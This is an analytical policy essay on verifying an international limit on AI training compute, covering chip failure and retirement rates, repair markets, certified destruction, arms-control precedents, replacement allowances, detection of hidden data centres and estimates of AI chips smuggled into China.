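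Some chips also disappear without leaving anything to certify, for instance when a ship sinks. Removing them from the account on the owner's word would bring back the loophole, but counting them forever would be unfair to an honest owner under a capacity cap. The account could list unconfirmed losses separately, with a limit based on the training threshold, since even 0.1% of a million H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

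### How often chips fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model. In 54 days, a job on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 of the stoppages. Those 220 amount to about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, explains that this is not a 9% chip failure rate, as people often claim, because Meta counted interrupted jobs, and most GPU memory errors go away once the chip has switched to spare memory and restarted.

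*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Meta, reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 22.9% of them and faulty GPU computation 7.4%. With eight GPUs in a server, these two causes together produced about three interruptions a year for every hundred GPUs, a third of the earlier rate. The true figure for GPU faults is somewhat higher, because another category includes some of them. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to isolating malfunctioning GPUs quickly.

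One bad machine can cause many interruptions. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), operators also remove machines that are slow or look likely to fail, so removal doesn't prove that a machine has a defect.

Counts of physically replaced chips are more useful for a stock account, but rarer. At Delta, an American academic computing cluster, staff replaced six cards in total among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Zeoli gives the yearly replacement rates as 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The 0.45% rate used earlier to judge random return requests appears to come from these data. The H100 rate implies only two replacements, so the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%.

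Other evidence suggests more frequent problems. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and only the vendor could do many of the repairs, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). That figure covers hardware failures in general, so it isn't the rate at which chips die. H100s also have memory errors about 3.2 times as often as A100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Chinese repairers say that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs fixing, but they mostly see the ones that break, and some of those have run around the clock for years.

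A dishonest owner could pass off job failures as dead chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. At Delta's H100 rate, staff would replace only about 820 of those GPUs in that time. The owner could show inspectors a genuine log of thousands of failures and claim that thousands of chips had died, so inspectors would need to see each dead chip.

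### When owners retire working chips

Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and space. Google's cloud service shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 after eight years, and both services retired the K80 after about seven. Zeoli says that neither company retired these models because the chips had stopped working. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 27,756 V100s ran at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, which the chip can detect but not correct.

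Companies depreciate chips on a different schedule from the one on which chips break or are retired. Depreciation spreads a machine's cost over its expected useful life, so a $40,000 chip with a four-year life adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). In January 2025 Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion (Feeley 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Amazon instead shortened the life it assumes for servers. Singh, in *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*, puts the typical life of AI hardware at about five years.

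Investors argue about these periods because they affect reported profits. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal points out that the accounting can be wrong even if old chips still work. A chip may also work perfectly well after its value in the accounts has reached zero.

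If a company wrote off 100,000 H100s over 5.5 years and they failed at Delta's rate, about 95,600 would still work at the end. Even if 5% failed each year, about 75,000 would still work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in October 2026 that his company would probably keep using GPUs after they were fully depreciated, and that an H100 was worth more than a year before. A treaty that let owners remove chips when they wrote them off would therefore release mostly working hardware.

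### What a retired board still contains

A server can also fail while all its AI chips are sound. In Meta's newer data, software bugs, storage drives, network equipment and maintenance caused many of the interruptions. If an owner scraps a server because its main circuit board has failed, a repairer may find eight working H100s inside. Even a damaged accelerator has parts that someone could use again:

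| Recovered part | Possible use | Entry in the stock account |
|---|---|---|
| Whole accelerator module | Works in another server | One working chip |
| Processor and memory together | Works after repair or on a replacement board | One chip, with its original identity |
| Memory alone | Spare part, if someone can remove it undamaged | No capacity, but a controlled part |
| Fans, power supplies and cables | Repair of other servers | None |

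The processor should carry the chip's identity, because it does the computing and is the hardest part to replace. On an H100, the processor and memory share one package, so they would usually stay together. Suppose a workshop receives 100 broken modules, 60 with a good package on a bad board and 40 with a bad package on a good board. With perfect recombination, it could make 40 working chips. An account that tracked circuit boards might list those 40 under the identities of modules whose processors had failed.

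China already has a repair trade for such chips, mostly for models that US rules ban from sale there. In July 2025 about a dozen small firms offered repairs, mainly of H100s and A100s, according to a Reuters investigation carried in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One firm in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month. Buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal in China, but Nvidia is not allowed to service restricted models there and calls using them without its support "a nonstarter".

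Repairing a broken chip appears to be much cheaper than replacing it. The larger firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair. Thubron's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* reports that an H100 sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on the Chinese black market at the time, so a repair cost about 3% to 6% of a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* reports that older Nvidia hardware has risen sharply in price where newer hardware is unavailable, so the incentive to repair has probably grown since.

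At full capacity the two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year. If chips in China failed at Delta's H100 rate, a stock of about a million would produce that many failures. A million is the top of Scher and colleagues' range for H100s smuggled into China. The stock may be that large, but other explanations for the repair capacity are at least as likely. The chips may fail more often after years of hard use, some repairs may be as minor as a new fan, and the firms may not always be busy. The figures are also more than a year old. They still show that commercial workshops can return thousands of chips to use, enough to matter to any treaty with a low training threshold.

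A treaty could license repair shops instead of banning them. A licensed shop would accept only registered chips, report the result of each repair, and keep any leftover processors until inspectors collected them. The chips would still be counted during repair, because the draft treats them as working throughout.

### Powering off, disabling and destroying

A party that wants to take chips out of use can seal them in storage, disable them permanently or destroy them. No regime has done any of this with AI chips, so the entries below are estimates:

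| End state | Main cost | How easily a party could reverse it | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered off under seal | Lost use, plus storage and monitoring | Within days or weeks | Identity and function tests on entry, then continuous monitoring |
| Permanently disabled | The chip's full value, plus testing of the method | Unknown until specialists have tried | A witnessed procedure, and evidence that nobody can undo it |
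| Physically destroyed | The chip's full value, plus about $27 of inspectors' time | Impossible once the processor is in fragments | Identity check, witnessed destruction and a check of the fragments |

Scher and colleagues would require the operator to turn AI hardware off wherever the Coalition Technical Body could not be confident that nobody was using it for prohibited work. Inspectors or approved equipment would continually confirm that it stayed off, but the operator would not have to seal the chips or move them into storage. A power meter would help a great deal in checking a cluster left in its racks. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 129 running chips would draw about 90 kilowatts, which should be easy to notice in a hall where the hardware is meant to be off.

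Inspectors would have to test chips as they went into storage. Otherwise an owner could seal up dummy chips and run the real ones elsewhere. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. With one seal on each eight-chip server, that many would cover about 184,000 chips.

The income lost by storing chips would usually be far greater than the cost of guards and cameras. At CoreWeave's list price of about $2.70 per chip per hour, 10,000 A100s could earn up to $237 million a year. The owner could also start using stored chips again. Once running, 10,000 H100s would need only 28 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, so other governments would have little time to respond after a seal was broken.

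Disabling a chip has few advantages over destroying it. The owner loses the chip either way, but inspectors have to worry that someone will find a way to revive a disabled one. The draft treats "permanently inoperable" chips as equal to destroyed ones, which seems too generous unless each method of disabling chips has been tested.

Remote disabling would need features that existing chips lack. Ansari counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature ways to govern computing, and argues that such hardware should reliably reveal tampering, even if it can't prevent all of it. That standard suits sealed storage, because inspectors return to check for tampering. It is less useful for a disabled chip that has left the account, because nobody would inspect it. Disabled chips should therefore stay in the account until someone destroys them.

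Destruction is more final, but inspectors have to be sure of what they are destroying. They can identify a working chip by its built-in key, but usually not a dead one. An owner could put the serial number of a working H100 on a dead one, have inspectors shred the dead one, and keep the working chip. The faulty processors that chip factories discard would make convincing substitutes, so inspectors would also have to make sure that factories destroyed them.

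A sound procedure would begin when the chip left its rack. Inspectors would match its serial number and physical markings to the register, seal it in a container and escort it to the shredder. They would try to power up each chip and X-ray some of the dead ones to confirm that the right processor was inside. After shredding, they would check that no processor had survived whole, and only then issue the certificate. If two inspectors each earned $130,000 a year and spent ten minutes together on each chip, their pay would come to about $27 a chip, far less than the roughly $15,000 that a working used H100 might sell for.

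### What earlier treaties required

Arms-control treaties give several models for the missing annex. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years by burning, crushing, exploding or launching them, while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty let the owner first remove the nuclear device and guidance system, which could go into other weapons because the treaty limited missiles and not warheads.

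A chip agreement could not extend that exemption to processors. If owners could remove the processor before inspectors crushed the circuit board, inspectors would certify the board's destruction while the owner kept the more important part. The agreement could safely let owners keep fans and power supplies.

Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union cut up heavy bombers and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that each could confirm the other's work by satellite. Satellites can't identify a shredded H100, so American and Chinese inspectors could instead both attend the shredding of either country's chips and each keep samples of the fragments.

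New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how disabling equipment instead of destroying it can lead to disputes. The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine missile launchers and stopped counting them under the treaty. In 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons or that the launchers could no longer launch missiles. That dispute involved only 97 bombers and launchers, so disabling 100,000 chips could lead to many more.

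The Chemical Weapons Convention requires destruction to be "essentially irreversible" but lets each country choose its own method, apart from a few that it forbids, such as dumping weapons at sea. A similar rule would suit chips, because their designs change every year or two and a fixed shredding method might soon be out of date. The convention also covers production facilities. Its parties declared 97, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them, according to Scher and colleagues.

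Destroying the declared chemical weapons took until 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Chips are far safer to destroy than nerve gas, so a backlog should take less time to clear. But chips awaiting destruction would be as useful to a cheater as any others, so they would need seals and cameras until they were shredded.

Electronics recyclers already issue certificates of destruction, but these don't necessarily show that a chip no longer works. The US government's widely used guidelines for disposing of computer equipment are meant to prevent data recovery. An AI chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a recycler could honestly certify that the data were gone and leave the chip in working order. R2, a common certification for recyclers, is meant to prevent pollution and protect data, and it favors reuse over shredding. That is sensible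 for laptops, but for this part of the stock account, destroying chips is better than reusing them.

The recycler also works for the owner. A treaty could use the same recycling plants and much of the same paperwork, but it would also need outside inspectors, a record for each serial number, and proof that the processor had been physically broken up.

### Replacing worn-out chips

Any agreement that permits some chip production has to specify how many new chips owners may have. The production limit in the MIRI draft would allow owners to replace ageing chips, but Scher and colleagues don't explain how the governing council would determine how many chips had aged out.

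If the council used an accounting life of five years, it would let a country with a million H100-equivalents replace 200,000 a year. If only 8,200 failed each year and owners kept the rest running, capacity would grow by almost 192,000 a year and nearly double in five years, even though the council had approved only replacements.

Tying production to certified destruction would prevent this:

replacement allowance = capacity certified as destroyed in the previous period

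If inspectors certified the destruction of 2,000 H100-equivalents in one quarter, the country could receive new chips totaling 2,000 H100-equivalents in the next. The allowance has to be measured in computing capacity rather than the number of chips, because replacing chips one for one with faster ones increases total computing power. Owners could still get more efficient chips by giving up the same capacity in old ones. If the council wanted to allow expansion, it could vote for a separate amount.

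A data centre that did not want to wait three months for a replacement could draw on a small sealed reserve, just as Iran replaced failed centrifuges from storage. The new chips would then refill the reserve.

Under this rule, even a dead chip would have value, because its certificate would carry the right to buy a new one. Owners would have good reason to hand in broken chips rather than store them. They would also have more reason to pass off factory rejects as registered chips, so the identity checks would matter more.

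If no chips were replaced, wear would reduce the stock slowly. At the failure rate of Delta's H100s, half the chips would fail in about 84 years. The rate would surely rise as the chips aged, but even at 5% a year, half would take nearly 14 years to fail. Parties that wanted a production halt to shrink the world's computing capacity within a decade would also have to destroy working chips.

### The owners' objection

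Owners would reasonably object that destroying retired chips wastes hardware that can work for years and is still valuable. Shredding 100,000 working H100s worth $15,000 each would destroy $1.5 billion of equipment that universities or hospitals might want.

The MIRI draft would not require this of a party that stayed in the agreement. An owner could keep running old chips in a monitored data centre or sell them to another one, and would have to destroy them only to have them removed from the account. The objection is stronger for broken chips and spare parts, because the draft's ban on unapproved salvage could turn a $2,800 repair into a total loss, though allowing licensed repair would resolve most of that problem.

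Owners who can't use their chips could put them in monitored storage. This preserves the hardware in case the rules change, but someone has to cover the lost income. Governments could share that cost or buy the chips outright. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. A million H100s at $15,000 each would cost $15 billion. The price would probably rise once owners knew governments had to buy, so the agreement should fix a valuation date in advance.

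Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. Governments would have to match what a repairer would pay. If a working H100 sells for $15,000, a repair costs $2,800 and half of all repairs succeed, a broken chip is worth about $4,700 to a repairer. A country with 8,200 failures a year would spend $41 million a year to buy every broken chip at $5,000. Owners would have no financial reason to break working chips, because they could sell them for three times as much.

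On a black market where working H100s sell for $45,000, the same broken chip would be worth nearly $20,000, so an offer of $5,000 would attract few sellers. Raising the offer to match the black-market value would make it profitable to break a working H100 that sold for $15,000 in the legal market. Purchases would therefore work best where owners could find few illegal buyers. Elsewhere, governments would have to rely on repair licences and investigation.

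## Finding chips that were never declared

Repair licences and destruction certificates work only for chips that inspectors know about. Hidden stock consists of chips that an owner should have declared but didn't, so inspectors have no serial number or address for them.

A state can hide existing AI chips more easily than it can make new ones in secret, because hiding them takes only a building with enough power and cooling, while a secret chip factory is very hard to build. If inspectors entered every chip factory in the world on the day an agreement took effect, they could count each new chip from then on. But a company that had bought 20,000 H100s through a front company two years earlier would still have them, and most would keep working for years.

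### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide enforcement into three tasks and ask whether each would still work as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

The first task, which they call preventing escape, is to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules. They expect this to work at any threshold, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole building. Lower thresholds make the task more expensive, since more people could break the rules. The task also depends on finding ways to monitor chips that lack built-in security, and it is unclear whether outside measurements can do this in every case.

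Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means making sure every new chip goes into a monitored facility. The last resort is to halt production, which is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. If cruder chips became good enough for a violation, a secret factory would be easier to build. But it would still be larger and easier to find than the computer rooms inspectors would be looking for at the same threshold.

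For the remaining task, detecting hidden capacity, inspectors can't fall back on switching off a building, because they haven't found it yet. A smaller site gives off weaker signals, and more ordinary buildings resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail before the other two tasks. Yet two of the eight proposals they compare, by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no detection methods.

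Their ranking covers only technical feasibility, not whether a government would let foreign inspectors switch off its data centres. A refusal could block the first task long before any technical problem did.

### Untraced chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use two figures from Epoch AI to show how much outsiders can find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner and located facilities that held about 15% of the total.

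The 15% figure appears to be older than the 20.2 million total beside it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the same percentage for 13 large American sites, which had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Those sites would make up only 12% of 20.2 million.

By September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *AI data centers*. The database has since grown to 99 sites, and the five largest have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as all 13 sites in the first version. The world's total capacity has also grown. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

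This progress is weak evidence of how well anyone could find a site whose owner was hiding it. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, so publicity often helps. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources.

Most of the untraced chips probably have ordinary owners. The 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China consist of legal purchases and Huawei's chips. Epoch AI lists the owners of the other 3.4 million as "Other", a category that includes research laboratories, firms that buy their own chips, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and dozens of small cloud companies. The largest of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, advertises for customers and has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents,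 that would be enough for about a quarter of the 3.4 million.

Chips with a known owner can also go missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns chips, not which country they are in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000 of them. The gap of roughly 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, but knowing the buyer was not enough to locate the chips.

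Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The Megaspeed case suggests that a hidden cluster could exceed this limit, because it could also include chips that researchers had traced to a legitimate buyer.

### What each detection method can find

The table combines the assessments of Koopmanschap and Barten with those of Scher and colleagues, who rate each method by cluster size and assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. Both sets of assessments are mostly untested.

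| Method | What it can reveal | Where it weakens | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal imaging | Cooling equipment, substations and waste heat | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts | None |
| Aircraft | The same features in more detail | At similar sizes | Permission to fly over |
| Power records | A large load that stays steady day and night | Below about 10,000 | Help from electricity companies |
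| Sales records | Who bought chips, and how many | At about 100 and below, and wherever smugglers broke the trail | Records from sellers and customs |
| Interviews | Undeclared sites and false declarations | Below about 100 | Access to staff and suppliers |
| Whistleblowers | Sites known only to insiders | At no fixed size, though small sites have fewer insiders | A safe way to report |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a suspected building contains AI chips | At no fixed size, though small sites produce too many suspects | A right to enter undeclared sites |

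A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data showing that 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall towers beside a small building therefore stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. All the equipment for a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

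The 10-megawatt limit relies heavily on one study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

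Satellite images show signs of heat and power use, which are only loosely related to computing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has about 11,800 H100-equivalents for every 10 megawatts its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 4,800. A site full of Huawei's chips would therefore become visible at less than half the computing capacity of a site with chips as efficient as Colossus 2's. As chips become more efficient, more capacity will fit below 10 megawatts.

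Power records have a similar size limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit all of those, but other businesses also use large, steady amounts of power. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, in case someone has secretly turned one into a data centre.

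A search for hidden sites that use about 100 kilowatts would produce more false alarms than inspectors could handle. Suppose a check of power records flags 90% of hidden sites and 1% of other customers. If a country has ten hidden sites among 1,000 customers that use about 10 megawatts, inspectors get nine real leads and ten false ones. With ten hidden sites among a million customers that use about 100 kilowatts, the same check produces nine real leads and 10,000 false ones. The United States has millions of customers of roughly that size.

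Sales records are the best complement to satellites because their usefulness doesn't depend on the size of a building. Scher and colleagues rate them "very useful" to international inspectors for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, but only "somewhat useful" to national authorities for clusters of 100 or fewer. The difference is odd because national authorities would have the complete records, while international inspectors might see only samples. The lower rating seems safer to use, since small lots pass through more resellers and any of those sales could go unrecorded.

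Interviews and whistleblowers are more likely to expose a hidden site when more people know about it. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward, because governments would probably sign an agreement like theirs only if public concern about AI were widespread. They suggest that national leaders describe reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. A government could still choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so 1% might be far too high for a state project.

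Inspectors could settle a suspicion with a challenge inspection, a visit to an undeclared site that another party suspects. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a large data centre can immediately tell what it is. Small sites are also easy to recognise from inside, but inspectors must first have a reason to go there. In the example with 10,000 false leads, 25 teams checking two buildings a day could visit them all in a year of 200 working days. The cost would be tolerable, but it would be harder to persuade a government to let foreigners search 10,000 ordinary businesses.

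Spies and sensors can also help, within limits. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, so intercepting outside communications reveals little. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to a building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten think these sensors could be especially helpful with underground sites.

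An operator trying to hide chips can weaken most of these signals. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They stress that researchers know little about this. Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellites and power records each missed 40% of sites of a given size, and their misses were unrelated, only 16% of those sites would escape both. The misses are less likely to be unrelated when an operator is deliberately trying to defeat both methods.

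### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggled chips are the best-documented part of the stock that sales records would miss. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and several researchers have estimated how many went there anyway:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
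| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| MIRI draft | To 2025 | None | 100,000 to 1 million H100s |

The first three rows give the 90% ranges that Epoch AI reports. ChinaTalk is a newsletter about China and technology. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its own announcement, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), gives a looser range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Scher and colleagues state their range without explaining how they reached it, so it deserves less weight than the others.

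Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say someone diverted:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The known smuggling cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If 200,000 of them reached China, the true total would be 800,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 2 million at 10%, and 250,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the plausible range as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Allowing for these uncertainties, it estimates that 530,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

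The Super Micro case, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, with about 111,000, account for almost 90% of the alleged total. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs were found in a warehouse in Malaysia, that total would fall by about two-fifths. Epoch AI allowed for this possibility in its model.

The other estimate starts with sellers in China. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found dozens of them in 2024. Some handled a few dozen chips a month, while one described an order of 2,000. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers by the probable sales of each, then added chips that buyers had imported without going through these sellers. For example, 80 sellers with 2,000 chips each would make 160,000 a year. If those were 82% of all smuggled chips, as Epoch AI assumes, the total would be about 195,000. This method gave 700,000 H100-equivalents over the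 two years, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The published estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model to estimate sales in China. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

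Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 64,000 to 107,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, also found diverted chips in six months of government records. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

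Beijing could declare China's smuggled chips under a treaty, since selling them is legal there and their owners have little to fear from their own government. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that these chips make up roughly a third of the country's AI chips by capacity. Checking that none were missing from the declaration would be difficult, because Nvidia's records for them end at a front company in another country and the later sales in China were often small. If Beijing left out 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled, the missing 6,600 could perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit, in less than two days.

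### Would a covert project be caught?

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now. A serious project needs thousands of chips, many skilled people and a supply chain, so even a secret state programme would leave evidence in several places. They expect some small clusters to go undetected for a long time. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic because they expect small clusters to become dangerous.

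The two pairs of judgements about what inspectors can see are close: in both, satellites are reliable at 10,000 H100-equivalents and nearly useless at 100. They differ mainly on which size matters, and that depends on the training threshold. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a prohibited run within a year needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites can find unless someone hides the site well. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the run needs only about 32, and no method finds most clusters of that size.

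A low limit can still be useful even if someone breaks it. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ as a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Some models already exceed that limit, so a cheat who slightly exceeded it would probably end up with a model no better than those already in use. To go much further, they would need more chips or better algorithms, and the agreement would also ban research into better algorithms.

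That defence depends on the research ban. If the number of operations needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a project that now needs 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 370 in three years. It would shrink from a size that satellites can find to one that fits in a few containers. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend studying how much a research ban could slow this fall, but they do not estimate it.

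Distributed training could also help a covert project. If researchers found a way to train well over slow connections, a state could divide 50,000 H100-equivalents among 50 sites of 1,000, each too small for satellites to identify reliably. Together the chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, or half that if the slow connections left them idle half the time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such methods might eventually also work on consumer graphics cards, which their analysis does not cover.

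Dividing the chips among more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each of the 50 sites had a 5% chance of being found in a year, independently of the others, inspectors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If each had a 0.5% chance, they would have only a 22% chance. One discovery might lead inspectors to the rest through shared suppliers, staff or payments, but it might not if the organisers had kept the sites separate.

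Who runs the project matters as much as its size, and there is much more reason to be confident of finding chips hidden by a private group than by a government. If a private group hides 1,000 chips, its own government searches for it using company records, power bills and undercover officers. A state that hides the same number controls all of these and can refuse or delay a visit. Foreign inspectors would then have to rely on satellites (which work poorly for a project that small), sales records from other countries, defectors and spies.

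Governments could test some of these claims before signing an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest funding trial searches that use satellite data and public information. In a useful trial, one team would set up clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips in ordinary buildings, and another would try to find them without being told where to look. The results would still overstate how well searches would work in a hostile state, but they would replace a detection limit that now comes largely from one researcher's program and four small data centres.
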